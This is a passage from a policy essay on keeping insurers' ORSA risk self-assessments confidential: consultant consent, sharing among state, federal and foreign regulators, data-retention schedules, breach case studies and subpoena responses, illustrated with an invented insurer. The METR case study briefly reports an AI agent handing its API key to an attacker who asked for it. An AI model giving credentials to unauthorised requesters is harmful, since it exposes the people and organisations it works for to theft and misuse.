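In its guidance on sharing, the NAIC reads the model act as requiring the insurer's written consent before a consultant sees the ORSA report. The act itself requires the agreement with the consultant to "provide for the insurer's written consent", but does not specify what the insurer is consenting to or whether it needs a reason to refuse. Under Delaware's governance law, consultant agreements must require the insurer's consent only before anyone makes the information public, so the insurer cannot stop the consultant from reading it.

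Requiring the insurer's consent is useful when the insurer knows something the commissioner does not. Gulfside might point out that Breakwater advises its largest rival, ask for another consultant, or agree on condition that Breakwater reads the report in the department's offices. The requirement may also encourage candour, because the staff who write the report know that no outside consultant will read it without the company's agreement.

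An insurer in trouble has the strongest reason to refuse. If Gulfside suspects that a competent modeller will show it is short of capital, it can reject Breakwater and then the next candidate, citing confidentiality each time. The commissioner will struggle to tell whether the concern is genuine.

The commissioner has other options. Department staff can study the report, examiners can call for the papers behind it, and the NAIC can help without the insurer's consent. The NAIC acknowledges some doubt about whether the ORSA law or the examination law governs ORSA information that a department shares during an examination. If only the examination law applied, the ORSA consent rule would not apply. The NAIC advises departments to sign a written agreement with the consultant either way.

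Insurers probably rarely refuse consent, since few would want to antagonise their regulator. Delay may be more common, and could do as much harm if an insurer is running out of money. The NAIC reduces the opportunities for delay by advising other states to let an insurance group's lead state decide whether to use outside help, so that the group has one consultant to consider instead of several.

A legislature could let insurers object without letting them block the review. For example, Gulfside might have ten working days to object in writing, on the grounds that Breakwater has a conflict of interest or poor security. If the objection was sound, the commissioner would choose another consultant or have Breakwater read the report on the department's premises. Otherwise the review would go ahead. The commissioner could also approve a panel of consultants in advance, as the FCA does for the experts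 it hires directly, and hear objections to them before any case became urgent.

Insurers would lose a real protection if they gave up the veto, and some might write less in their reports. British firms manage without one, but their experience doesn't show how candid American insurers would be, because British regulators can order a skilled-person review of matters the firm never disclosed. Removing the veto still seems worthwhile in any industry where firms can fail quickly, because a veto is most harmful when expert advice is most needed.

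### Workpapers that copy the report

The NAIC treats an insurance department's analysis of an ORSA report as the department's own work product. The department can give that analysis to a consultant under a written agreement and its usual policies for confidential workpapers. It does not need the insurer's consent to share genuine analysis, but the NAIC leaves open whether it needs consent to share workpapers that merely "copy and paste" from the report.

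Suppose a department analyst pastes Gulfside's paragraph about the two hurricanes into a memo to Breakwater. Gulfside could fairly complain that the department had shared part of its report without permission. If the analyst instead wrote that a second severe hurricane would leave the company $200 million short, Breakwater would learn the same confidential information even though the memo didn't quote the report.

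The model act can be read either way. The required agreement governs "information provided pursuant to this Act", which describes an insurer's filing better than a department's memo. But a paragraph pasted from the filing into the memo is still information that the insurer provided.

A rule that protected only copied text would encourage analysts to paraphrase, and a hurried paraphrase can introduce mistakes that a quotation would not. The Federal Reserve's rules offer a better test, because they protect any part of a document that "contains or would reveal" supervisory information. A similar test for ORSA would treat copied and paraphrased text the same way.

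Applying that test to consent would also greatly expand the insurer's veto. Any useful memo about Gulfside's capital reveals something about it, so the commissioner could hardly brief a consultant without permission. A drafter who adopts the broad test should therefore replace the veto with a right to object. Until the law changes, a cautious department would ask for consent before sharing a memo that reproduces passages from the report, and notify the insurer when it shares other analysis. The NAIC already recommends such notice in coordinated examinations, where several states examine a group together.

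### A checklist for the agreement

A commissioner can use this list when drafting an agreement, and an insurer can use it when deciding whether to consent. The list does not cover storage periods or subpoenas.

| Term | What to write | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Set minimum controls, an access log and a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches | The consultant cannot list everyone who opened the report |
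| Written acceptance | Have the consultant and each person with access sign | The access log contains a name with no signature on file |
| Legal authority | Name the statute that protects the consultant's copy | The consultant cites only its own contract |
| Ownership | Cover the consultant's workings as well as the report | The consultant refuses to hand over its spreadsheet |
| Use limit | Allow only the tasks that the commissioner assigns | The consultant offers other clients a benchmark built on insurers' filings |
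| Advisory role | Require the commissioner's staff to record their own reasons for a decision | Staff cannot explain an order without calling the consultant |
| Conflicts | Require a client list and updates during the review | The insurer learns from the trade press that the consultant advises a rival |
| Consent or objection | Set a deadline and require reasons for refusing | Refusals come mainly from insurers with weak capital |
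| Workpapers | Protect anything that would reveal the insurer's information | A memo sent without consent contains whole paragraphs from the report |
| Enforcement | Let the insurer sue the consultant for misusing its data | The insurer proves misuse but has to wait for the commissioner to act |

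## Sharing with other regulators

A commissioner cannot tell another regulator what to do with a report, as they can with a consultant. Under the text in Vermont Statutes Online, to receive a report, another state's commissioner, a federal agency or a foreign supervisor need only agree in writing to keep it confidential and confirm that it has the legal authority to do so.

### Why a second regulator may need the report

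Suppose Gulfside owns a smaller insurer in another state, and the smaller company relies on Gulfside for extra capital after a bad storm. That state's commissioner could examine the smaller company's books and find nothing wrong, because the danger appears in Gulfside's forecast that two hurricanes would leave Gulfside $200 million short.

Regulators also need to share reports on international groups. Under a July 2026 draft of the NAIC's guidance manual, a group whose main supervisor is abroad may file a report on its US insurers alone, as long as that supervisor gives the lead state reports on the rest of the group. If the supervisor doesn't provide them, the insurer should. The commissioner should then ask the foreign supervisor about any concerns.

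Sharing also saves regulators work. The Federal Reserve supervises some insurance groups, and its framework in the Federal Register (2022) commits it to rely as far as possible on other supervisors' work, including reports from state insurance regulators. The NAIC model act lists requests from federal agencies and international supervisors among the reasons for requiring an ORSA from an insurer that would otherwise be exempt because of its size.

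When a regulator shares a self-assessment with a regulator in another jurisdiction, that jurisdiction's laws apply to the copy. Vermont's law has no clause protecting copies held by other regulators, and its legislature probably could not write an effective one, because it cannot change another state's public-records law. A newspaper can request the document from every regulator that has a copy, and can obtain it if even one of them lacks a good exemption.

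### From request to transfer

The ORSA procedure has four steps:

1. Another regulator asks for the material. The commissioner "may, upon request, share" it, and is therefore free to refuse.
2. The recipient agrees in writing to maintain the material's confidentiality and privileged status. The NAIC expects state regulators to do this mostly through a master agreement, which saves them from negotiating a new promise for each report.
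3. The recipient verifies in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the material confidential.
4. The commissioner sends the material.

Read literally, "upon request" means a commissioner cannot send a report to another regulator who hasn't asked for it. A commissioner who finds a problem at Gulfside may have to call the other regulator and suggest requesting the report.

The third step matters most, because a regulator cannot keep a promise of confidentiality if its public-records law compels disclosure. The recipient's own written statement is enough under the act, but the NAIC advises the sending state to check that the recipient has adopted the ORSA confidentiality provisions or a statute with similar protection. A list of adopting states is not enough for this check. The NAIC's *Implementation of Model #505* (2021) maps the states that have acted on the ORSA model, but includes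 a warning that it does not show whether each state's law contains every element. Such a map can miss differences like Arkansas's narrower wording. The sender should ask the recipient to quote the exemption it would rely on.

The four steps don't include the insurer's consent, which the law provides for when the recipient is a consultant, so a troubled insurer cannot stop its regulators from sharing its report with each other. The law also doesn't require anyone to tell the insurer about a transfer, so Gulfside may not know how many regulators hold its report. A drafter could require the commissioner to give each insurer an annual list of those regulators, perhaps with an exception for investigations.

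### Protecting material that arrives from elsewhere

The same law requires Vermont's commissioner to keep material received from others confidential or privileged if it arrived "with notice or the understanding" that the law where it came from treats it that way. The commissioner doesn't have to decide whether a German insurer's filing would be secret under Vermont's own rules. The sender should still mark the document and name the law that protects it, because otherwise the recipient is left to argue about what both sides understood.

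Without this duty, regulators elsewhere would have little reason to send Vermont anything. A legislature that copies the duty also needs a matching public-records exemption. Vermont's exemption covers material that the department obtains under the ORSA law, which should include documents from other regulators. If another state exempted only what insurers file directly, its commissioner would have a duty to protect another regulator's document but might have no legal ground for refusing a newspaper's request for it.

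### Relying on the lead state's analysis

Regulators can avoid many of these problems by making fewer copies. Under the NAIC's recommended practice, the lead state reviews the full report and gives other states its analysis. States that still need the full report ask the lead state for access. When several states examine a group together, they put only their review papers in the shared file, leaving out the report and any substantial sections of it.

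States also share a shorter document, the Insurer Profile Summary, which a department's analysts update as they monitor a company. According to the NAIC's *Financial Analysis Handbook* (2026), a regulator can request an out-of-state insurer's profile from the insurer's home state or the lead state. Under other NAIC guidance, departments should preferably share it with states that have signed the master agreement.

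The lead state may overlook a problem that matters only to one subsidiary, and every state that relies on its analysis will miss it too. A commissioner who relied on a colleague's poor analysis is still responsible for the insurers in their own state. Commissioners can reduce this risk by sending the lead state specific questions, such as whether Gulfside plans to support its subsidiary after a second hurricane. The answer would reveal much less than the full report.

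The lead-state practice is only a recommendation. Under the model act, a commissioner can demand a summary report from any non-exempt insurer whose legal home is in the commissioner's state. The lead state therefore has the most control over access by states where the group only sells policies.

### When the recipient's law looks weak

If the sending state doubts that a recipient can keep the report confidential, the NAIC suggests considering four options, each with a different drawback for the recipient.

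| Option | What the recipient sees | Cost to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Designate the whole report a trade secret before sharing it | A full copy | It may have to defend the designation in court |
| Provide a read-only version that blocks copying | The full report, on screen | Its analysts must retype any figures they want to test |
| Allow viewing on site | The full report, for a limited time | It pays for travel, and its staff cannot easily go back to check a detail |
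| Refuse | Nothing from the report | It must rely on others' analysis or investigate for itself |

The trade-secret designation is the easiest option for the recipient but may also give the weakest protection. It helps only if the recipient's public-records law exempts trade secrets, and a court there could still reject the sender's label. A description of Gulfside's storm model might qualify as a trade secret. The forecast of a $200 million shortfall is a harder case, because disclosing it would embarrass Gulfside more than it would help a competitor build a better product.

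A read-only version removes the easiest way to copy the report, but the recipient's public-records law might still apply, since some of these laws cover documents that an agency uses as well as those it stores. Viewing the report on site is safer, but the analyst will take notes, which become the recipient's own records. Those notes could include the capital forecast, the most sensitive part of the report, so the two departments should agree beforehand on what the notes may contain.

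Refusing to share the report is the best way to keep it confidential, but it gives the least protection to the policyholders the other regulator is responsible for. Refusal makes sense when the other regulator is only curious. If that regulator has to decide whether Gulfside may keep selling policies, the regulator holding the report should at least offer to let the other's staff read it on site.

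### Supervisory colleges and the international memorandum

Regulators of an international insurance group often meet in a supervisory college to coordinate their work and exchange information about the group. The ORSA laws list college members among the permitted recipients. A US lead state does not always run the college, because the supervisor of the whole group may be foreign or, as the NAIC's *Group-Wide Supervision* notes, the Federal Reserve.

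If the 12 regulators in a college checked one another's confidentiality laws separately, each would have to study 11 foreign or out-of-state regimes, for a total of 132 checks. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), whose members come from more than 200 jurisdictions, reduces this work through a multilateral memorandum of understanding (IAIS, 2007). Each regulator must pass a review against the memorandum's common standard of confidentiality before signing, and other signatories can then rely on that review. The memorandum was revised in 2014 and now has 91 signatories, which account for more than three-quarters of the world's insurance premiums.

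The signatories include 24 US state regulators, but not Texas's, according to a list with entries up to January 2026. If a college includes a regulator that has not signed, IAIS (2021) advises that regulator to sign a similar long-term agreement.

The test is whether the applicant's domestic law gives protection "at least equivalent" to the memorandum's standard. That standard has four main parts:

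- Everyone who sees the information through their work has a legal duty of secrecy, including consultants and former employees.
- Regulators exchange confidential information only for purposes directly related to supervision.
- Anyone who receives the information later is under an equivalent duty.
- Passing it on in breach of that duty is unlawful.

An applicant submits its laws in English, and a team of supervisors from several regions reviews them. The existing signatories must then approve the application unanimously. They try to finish within a year, but an applicant whose law falls short must get it changed before approval. This check is stricter than the one the ORSA laws require, because other regulators examine the applicant's law instead of relying on its assurance.

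The standard is a minimum, so two signatories' laws can still differ. In some countries, the regulator can protect only certain classes of information. The IAIS interprets the duty of confidentiality as including a duty not to request information that the regulator has no power to protect. US states could usefully copy this rule, since a regulator should know the gaps in its own law better than anyone. However, the rule relies on the regulator that wants the document to refrain from requesting it.

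Reviewing a country's laws also doesn't show whether its officials will obey them. The Bank of Russia signed the memorandum in 2018 and is still listed as a signatory. A German supervisor can refuse to send it an insurer's report, because the memorandum lets the authority that holds confidential information decide each time whether to share it.

Under the memorandum, a recipient must get the sender's explicit consent before passing confidential information to anyone else, including another signatory. Before sharing it with another regulator or a law-enforcement agency, the recipient must also ensure that body agrees to keep the information confidential and has the legal authority to do so. A regulator that expects to pass information on should say so in its original request, naming the next recipient and the reason.

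One passage in an annex makes this rule less clear. It states that signatories "consent" to onward transfers that help other signatories, domestic financial authorities, law enforcement or the courts do their work, provided that the purpose stays the same and equivalent protection continues. On its own, this looks like advance consent, but the passage is expressly subject to the requirement for prior agreement and case-by-case decisions. The later IAIS guidance states only that signatories "may consent". A cautious recipient should therefore ask for consent before each transfer.

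Signatories will generally consent to an onward transfer if the insurer concerned explicitly agrees to it, but the memorandum does not give the insurer a veto.

The memorandum also does not create legal rights, so neither the sender nor the insurer can sue under it. A regulator that breaks the rules can lose its status as a signatory, but any legal penalty has to come from the recipient's domestic law, which is why the signatories check that law in advance.

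### Gulfside and three regulators

Arden, Belmar and Corran are invented states. Arden is Gulfside's lead state. Belmar is home to Gulfside's subsidiary and has the same ORSA confidentiality law as Arden. Gulfside only sells policies in Corran, but Corran contains the stretch of coast where Gulfside's storm model leaves out flood damage. Corran's public-records law exempts trade secrets but has no exemption for ORSA material.

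Belmar's commissioner reads Arden's analysis, which doesn't cover whether Gulfside would support the subsidiary after a second hurricane. The commissioner asks for the full report, relies on the master agreement for the written promise, and cites Belmar's statute. Arden checks the statute and sends a copy of the report.

Corran's commissioner asks for the report too. Arden would normally send its analysis instead, but the analysis also mentions the $200 million shortfall, and Corran's law may not protect either document. The NAIC's advice to check the recipient's law also applies to such analysis. Arden therefore invites a Corran analyst to read the report at Arden's offices.

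That choice affects what Gulfside will write next year. Suppose, as before, that fixing the flood gap is worth $5 million and that the record has an 8% chance of costing Gulfside $60 million. A full copy in Belmar adds 0.1 percentage points to that chance, and a full copy in Corran adds a whole point:

| Access | Chance of a $60 million loss | Expected cost | Gulfside's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
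| Arden only | 8.0% | $4.80 million | Records the gap |
| Full copies to Belmar and Corran | 9.1% | $5.46 million | Leaves it out |
| Full copy to Belmar, on-site viewing for Corran (adds 0.2 points) | 8.3% | $4.98 million | Records the gap |

With full copies everywhere, Corran's weak law would cost all three regulators the information, including the two that could have protected it.

If Corran's commissioner wants to stop Gulfside from selling policies on that coast, a judge will expect evidence, and an analyst's memory of a report viewed in another state's office won't be enough. Corran would still have to ask Gulfside about flood damage directly or send its own examiners, though it would know from the visit where to look.

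Corran could also ask Belmar for its copy. The ORSA law would let Belmar share it without asking Arden if Corran made the usual written promise and said it had the necessary legal authority. Arden can prevent this by adopting the international rule and requiring Belmar to agree, before Belmar receives the report, not to share it without Arden's consent.

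## Limiting how long data is kept

A copy can leak for as long as somebody keeps it. A consultant who reviewed Gulfside's report five years ago and still has the file can lose it to a hacker as easily as one who received it yesterday. The ORSA laws have a single line limiting storage, and it applies only to the NAIC and consultants.

### The ban on permanent databases

Under the law as published on Vermont Statutes Online, the commissioner's agreement with the NAIC or a consultant must bar the recipient from storing shared information "in a permanent database after the underlying analysis is completed". This probably stops a consultant from openly building a library of insurers' risk models, but it leaves many details to whoever drafts the agreement.

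The law does not say how many days data may be kept or define when an analysis ends. If Breakwater, the invented consultancy, expects to review next year's report too, it can argue that its analysis is ongoing. The law also bans only storage in a permanent database. A folder of documents on a laptop may not count as a database, and a database that Breakwater empties every ten years may not count as permanent. The law does not expressly require Breakwater to delete the report, return it or certify that it has done either.

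The ban covers "the information shared", a phrase that poorly describes Breakwater's notes or a spreadsheet it built from Gulfside's figures. A backup contains the shared information, but Breakwater could argue that a backup tape is not a database.

The commissioner and any other regulator that receives a copy of the report may keep it indefinitely unless another law forbids this. The commissioner can fill most of the gaps in the rules for consultants by contract, since the commissioner owns the shared information and directs its use, but the ORSA act does not require the commissioner to set a deletion date. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires authorities to delete data they no longer need.

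### Reasons to keep data and reasons to delete it

Old filings let a regulator compare years. If Gulfside forecast a $120 million shortfall last year and $200 million this year, the regulator should ask about the increase, which it could not see from either figure alone. Old forecasts also show how well Gulfside's managers forecast.

Regulators also need records to check their own decisions. The Federal Reserve could review its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank because it still had the files. Officials who decided badly would benefit from early deletion, so they should not set the deletion date.

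The law sometimes prevents the holder from deleting data. Public agencies generally may not destroy official records until a legally required period has ended, so a commissioner cannot simply promise an insurer to shred its report. Anyone who expects a lawsuit may also need a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting relevant material, because courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence.

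However, once a holder has deleted data, it cannot lose the data, reuse it for another client, or be made to produce it under a subpoena. Deletion may also make firms more candid. Suppose, as before, that repairing the flood gap is worth $5 million to Gulfside, and that a record of the gap has an 8% chance of costing the company $60 million. Suppose also that each year the commissioner keeps the report adds 0.1 percentage points to that chance. If the report is kept for one year, the expected cost is $4.86 million, which is less than the repair is worth, so Gulfside records the gap. If it is kept for seven years, the expected cost rises to $5.22 million and Gulfside leaves the gap out.

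### The OCC's email

In February 2025, Microsoft noticed an administrative account behaving oddly in the email system of the OCC, the national bank regulator. The OCC (2025) announced on 26 February that it had no indication of an impact on the financial sector. Six weeks later, it told Congress that an intruder had reached highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. It confirmed in a letter to bank chief executives that this included supervisory information the banks had provided.

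CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a major cybersecurity incident* cites a Bloomberg report of more than 150,000 exposed emails from 103 bank regulators, going back to May 2023. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* dates the break-in to June 2023. How much a retention limit would have helped depends on when the intruder began reading the emails. If the intruder arrived late and copied old mail, a rule deleting attachments after 90 days would have removed most of the material beforehand. If the intruder had been reading messages since mid-2023, deletion would have helped much less, because the intruder could have read each message the day it arrived.

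The OCC reset its credentials, tightened its email settings and increased its oversight of the contractor that managed the system. It also ordered outside reviews of the portal and file-transfer system that banks use to send documents. In February 2026 a well-meaning researcher found a vulnerability in the portal and related systems, including file transfer. The OCC fixed it the next day and concluded from its logs that nobody else had got in.

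After the breach, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon cut back what they sent the OCC electronically, but Citigroup, which was under an OCC consent order, did not, according to InvestmentNews' *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*. The OCC's on-site examiners kept their access, so the cutback is better evidence that a breach changes how banks share information than that it makes them less candid.

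In July 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC promised to read some material without copying it to their own systems. This goes further than better passwords because it reduces the amount of data they store. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) gives as examples network diagrams, detailed results of simulated attacks, specific weaknesses in computer controls, and succession plans. The list doesn't include capital forecasts, but it is open-ended. Examiners may still take a copy for the supervisory record if their superiors approve, and can sometimes accept a redacted version or a summary.

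When examiners read a document on the bank's systems, the bank has the only full copy. The OCC's *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026) describes the aim as access at all times during an examination, which does not help someone who wants to check the examiners' work three years later. A regulator that relies on this method should require the firm to keep the exact version the examiners read.

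### Sixteen years of chemical-plant assessments

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists. Plants reported their stocks of dangerous chemicals, and high-risk plants also assessed their own vulnerabilities and submitted plans for dealing with them. These self-assessments were confidential, and a leak could have helped someone attack the plant.

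An intruder got into a remote-access device serving the online filing system between 23 and 26 January 2024. CISA (2024) warned companies that their submissions from June 2007 to July 2023 might have been exposed. Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, so the filings were still at risk six months after the programme had stopped.

CISA found no evidence that the intruder got past the device or took any data. The filings were encrypted, and the intruder could not reach the keys. CISA still notified everyone potentially affected, because the number of people and organisations met the legal threshold for a major incident. Keeping filings for less time would have meant fewer notifications, though encryption seems to have protected the data.

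CISA took the system offline, investigated, and told users to change any reused passwords. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the agency offered 18 months of identity protection to people it had checked for terrorist ties from December 2015 onwards. It had never collected their contact details, so it had to ask the plants to pass on the warning. Collecting less data limited what a thief could take but made the victims harder to reach. Neither notice mentions deleting old submissions.

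### METR's two incidents

METR evaluates the capabilities and potential dangers of AI models, sometimes before a developer releases them. In August, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year. METR sorts its data into four categories, from published results up to highly sensitive information such as how a developer trains its models, when it plans to release them, and what has gone wrong inside the company. A developer's internal-use assessment would presumably belong in the top category.

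In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the researcher's largely AI-written software silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the credential that lets a program use a developer's models. The key worked only on public models, but over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 in credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages, and nobody had set a spending limit.

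In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. Around the same time, it accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website, and a bug could have let an outsider read unpublished results. The database should have held only data on non-sensitive models, but some sensitive model data had got into it by mistake. METR has not said how long that data had been there. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. The attackers probed the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug.

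METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a security lead, shut down old infrastructure, and made its credentials expire sooner. A short-lived key might not have helped much in March, because the attacker had also set up lasting access to the server and could perhaps have collected the next key there. Regular deletion could have helped more in the May case, because someone who has to decide every few months what to remove from a database has a chance of noticing data that should never have been in it.

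All of this is METR's own account, backed by a security firm it hired. METR also showed the text to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response.

### What METR's safeguards cover

METR had published a description of its controls that was accurate as of 17 February 2026, shortly before the first incident. METR assigns information to one of six confidentiality levels and labels documents and chat channels with their level. At the most restricted level, only researchers directly involved in evaluating an unreleased model may know which developer it came from, and only they can see what it writes. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even with colleagues who know what it is.

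New METR staff practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about leaks that are easy to overlook, such as a revealing meeting title on a room-booking screen, or confirming that METR does not have access to a particular model, which helps a listener narrow down which models it can access. METR also logs and reviews slips and near-misses.

The technical controls include physical or device-based login keys, approved computers, monitoring for suspicious activity, and encryption that lets only authorised devices open certain files. METR holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor examined the design of its controls at a particular date but did not test whether they worked over time.

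These are serious precautions, and an insurance commissioner could reasonably ask a consultant for many of them. Both incidents began outside the intended arrangement, one on a personal server and the other in a database that held data it shouldn't have. The published controls mostly govern who may see information and set no retention period, so a developer that wants its documents deleted by a certain date has to put that in its agreement with METR.

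### Originals, notes, conclusions and aggregates

A single deletion date would either destroy records of the reasons for a decision too early or keep the raw filing too long, so four kinds of material need separate rules.

The original is the filed report, including copies attached to emails. A consultant has little need for it once the commissioner has accepted the analysis, and 30 days is enough time to delete it. The commissioner needs it until staff have compared it with the next filing, or longer if a records law requires it.

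Working notes often repeat the most sensitive parts of the original, so a consultant should delete both at the same time. Breakwater may object that it needs its notes to defend its advice. It can first give them to the commissioner, who can keep them until the next comparison is complete and let Breakwater consult them if a dispute arises. The conclusions should include anything needed to explain the decision.

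Conclusions have to be kept for years because later reviewers will check them. They can be more damaging than the filing itself, so storing them that long requires tighter limits on who can see them.

An aggregate of several insurers' figures can be kept indefinitely if nobody can use it to work out any one insurer's figure. Suppose a department records that two coastal insurers have an average forecast shortfall of $150 million. The insurer with a $100 million shortfall can work out that Gulfside's is $200 million. If the average covered ten insurers, that insurer would learn only the combined total of the other nine. Even a safe aggregate should stay with the commissioner, because Breakwater could otherwise sell it as a benchmark.

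Deleting data cannremove everything a consultant has gained from it. If Breakwater improves its own storm model after studying ten insurers' models, deleting the insurers' reports does not undo the improvement. Only a limit on use, agreed before the work starts, can prevent this.

Backups need their own deletion date, because removing one file from a backup is often impractical. Organizations usually let each backup expire on a fixed cycle and delete the file again if anyone restores an old backup. A more thorough method is to encrypt each filing with a separate key and later destroy every copy of the key, which makes that filing unreadable in every backup as long as nobody saved an unencrypted version.

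### A schedule for one filing

SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) advises agreeing in writing, before any transfer, where the data will be stored, for how long, and how the recipient will return or destroy it. If nobody yet knows the right period, the parties can set dates to reconsider it. This advice is sound, although SIFMA is a trade association for the securities industry and some of its other advice goes too far. SIFMA argues, for instance, that examiners' need to see succession plans never justifies the risk of a leak.

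Suppose Arden, Gulfside's lead state, requires its insurance department to keep conclusions for seven years but lets it destroy a report once it no longer needs it. A schedule for the 2027 filing could look like this:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | Gulfside files its report, and Arden records the deletion dates |
| 15 June 2027 | Arden sends Breakwater an encrypted copy |
| 30 September 2027 | The commissioner accepts Breakwater's work in writing, which ends the "underlying analysis" |
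| 30 October 2027 | Breakwater hands over its notes and spreadsheet, then deletes them and the report |
| 28 January 2028 | Breakwater's last backup containing the report expires, and an officer certifies this |
| 1 June 2028 | Gulfside files its next report |
| 30 September 2028 | Arden finishes comparing the two reports and deletes the 2027 report and notes |
| 30 September 2034 | Arden deletes its conclusions on the 2027 report |

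The written acceptance on 30 September 2027 does the most work, because it fixes a moment that the ORSA laws leave undefined.

If a policyholder sues Gulfside on 10 October 2027 and says they plan to seek the regulator's papers, Arden and Breakwater should suspend deletion of the Gulfside material while their lawyers decide what they must keep. They should continue deleting other insurers' files on schedule. Arden should review the hold every six months so that the material isn't kept indefinitely because everyone has forgotten about the hold.

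### One year or seven

If a department deletes each annual report on its first anniversary, a thief who breaks in finds only the latest one from each insurer. With seven-year retention the thief finds seven. An intruder who stays undetected also sees new reports as they arrive. For n reports a year, kept for T years, an intruder who stays for S years sees on average

n × (T + S)

Press accounts of the OCC breach suggest that the intruders had access for at most 21 months, from May 2023 to February 2025, which is the figure used in the table's third row. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which one organisation stores all the ORSA reports, which the NAIC estimates at 300 a year.

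| Breach | Reports exposed, one-year retention | Reports exposed, seven-year retention |
|---|---|---|
| Gulfside's reports, brief intrusion | 1 | 7 |
| Department receiving 20 reports a year, brief intrusion | 20 | 140 |
| Same department, intruder stays 21 months | 55 | 175 |
| Store of all US reports, brief intrusion | 300 | 2,100 |

Short retention therefore helps most when the regulator also detects intruders quickly. It cuts the number of exposed reports by a factor of seven in the brief intrusion, but only by a factor of about three when the intruder stays for 21 months.

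Counting reports also overstates the harm when old ones lose value. If a report loses half its value to a competitor each year, seven annual reports are together worth only about twice as much as the latest one. Old reports keep more of their value to a plaintiff, and a description of a chemical plant's layout may stay accurate for decades.

Keeping full ORSA reports for about one year seems right. The main drawback is that Arden would find it harder to follow an insurer over a longer period, but it can still do most of this if it includes a few figures in its conclusions each year, such as the forecast shortfall and the capital available. Those figures would still be sensitive, but a thief would get only them instead of seven years of Gulfside's business plans.

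## Answering subpoenas and public-records requests

Someone may demand a report at any time until its holder deletes it. The ORSA laws protect reports from subpoenas and public-records requests, but a holder can lose that protection by missing a deadline or handing over the file.

### From arrival to decision

Suppose Breakwater, the commissioner's consultant, receives a demand for Gulfside's report. It should take six steps:

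1. Identify the requester and the law they are relying on. A lawyer's letter without a subpoena is only a request. Public-records laws generally apply to government agencies, so a journalist who writes to Breakwater probably has no right to the report.
2. Send a copy of the demand to Gulfside and the commissioner.
3. Preserve the report and everything made from it, even if the deletion date is close.
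4. Object in writing. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 45. Subpoena*, the objection is due within 14 days of service, or by the date for producing the documents if that comes sooner. Breakwater must state any privilege it claims and describe what it is withholding well enough for the other side to challenge the claim.
5. Let Gulfside intervene, which means joining the case to argue for itself.
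6. Ask the judge to read the material privately before ruling and, if production looks likely, to issue a protective order limiting who may see it.

If Breakwater objects on time, it can withhold the documents unless the other side asks for and gets a court order. Objecting works only for documents. If the subpoena orders Breakwater's modeller to testify, Breakwater has to ask the court to cancel it, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Filing an objection or a notice of intent* explains for one group of federal courts.

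Breakwater should claim the ORSA privilege before it claims trade secrecy. A federal judge must cancel a subpoena for privileged material if no exception or waiver applies, but can order production of trade secrets, on conditions, if the requester shows a substantial need that it cannot otherwise meet without undue hardship.

Submitting a document to a court can give the public another way to get it. HSBC accepted an outside monitor in 2012 to settle money-laundering and sanctions charges. The monitor's January 2015 report, which was more than a thousand pages long, identified significant deficiencies. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), the judge overseeing the settlement ordered the Justice Department to file the report and at first kept it sealed. Someone outside the case then asked to see it, and the judge agreed to release a redacted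 version. An appeals court reversed him in 2017, but only because it held that the report was not the kind of court document the public has a right to read. A holder should therefore ask the judge to read a document and return it, so that it never enters the court's file.

### Notice and intervention under the ORSA laws

Under the text in Vermont Statutes Online, the commissioner's agreement with the NAIC or a consultant must require the NAIC or consultant to notify the insurer promptly of any request or subpoena for the insurer's confidential information. The agreement must also require them to consent in advance to the insurer intervening in any court or administrative case that could force disclosure.

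These safeguards still matter even though the same law makes the material immune from subpoena, because a lawyer can sign and serve a subpoena before any judge has looked at it. The law gives Breakwater a good reason to refuse, but somebody has to raise it. A court can hold Breakwater in contempt for ignoring the subpoena. Complying would save Breakwater legal fees but disclose someone else's secrets. The state law's protection may also fail in a case about federal law, where federal privilege rules apply. Gulfside would then need to ask for a protective order instead.

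Notice from Breakwater matters most when Gulfside is not a party to the lawsuit. Under the federal rule, a lawyer who subpoenas documents before trial must first send a copy of the subpoena to every party, so Gulfside will learn of the subpoena anyway if policyholders sue it. But if an investor sues Gulfside's auditor, Gulfside may learn of the subpoena only from Breakwater.

Advance consent stops Breakwater from opposing Gulfside's request to join the case. It does not bind the judge, who can still refuse.

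The law does not define "prompt", and an objection may be due in 14 days, so the agreement should require notice within two working days. The safeguards also apply only to the NAIC and consultants. The ORSA section does not require commissioners to tell the insurer about a subpoena they receive, presumably because legislators expected them to fight it. But agencies sometimes stop fighting disclosure, as the leading federal case on confidential business information shows.

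### Federal exemptions for business and bank information

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) would apply to Gulfside's report if a federal agency, such as the Federal Reserve, obtained a copy. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency gets from someone outside it. For more than forty years, when a firm had to submit information, courts usually treated it as confidential only if releasing it would substantially harm the firm's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information.

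The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the requester wanted to know how much each store took in food stamps. The Agriculture Department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. A trial judge thought the predicted competitive harm was speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. The department chose not to appeal, which would have left the order in place, but a grocers' trade group intervened, appealed and eventually won.

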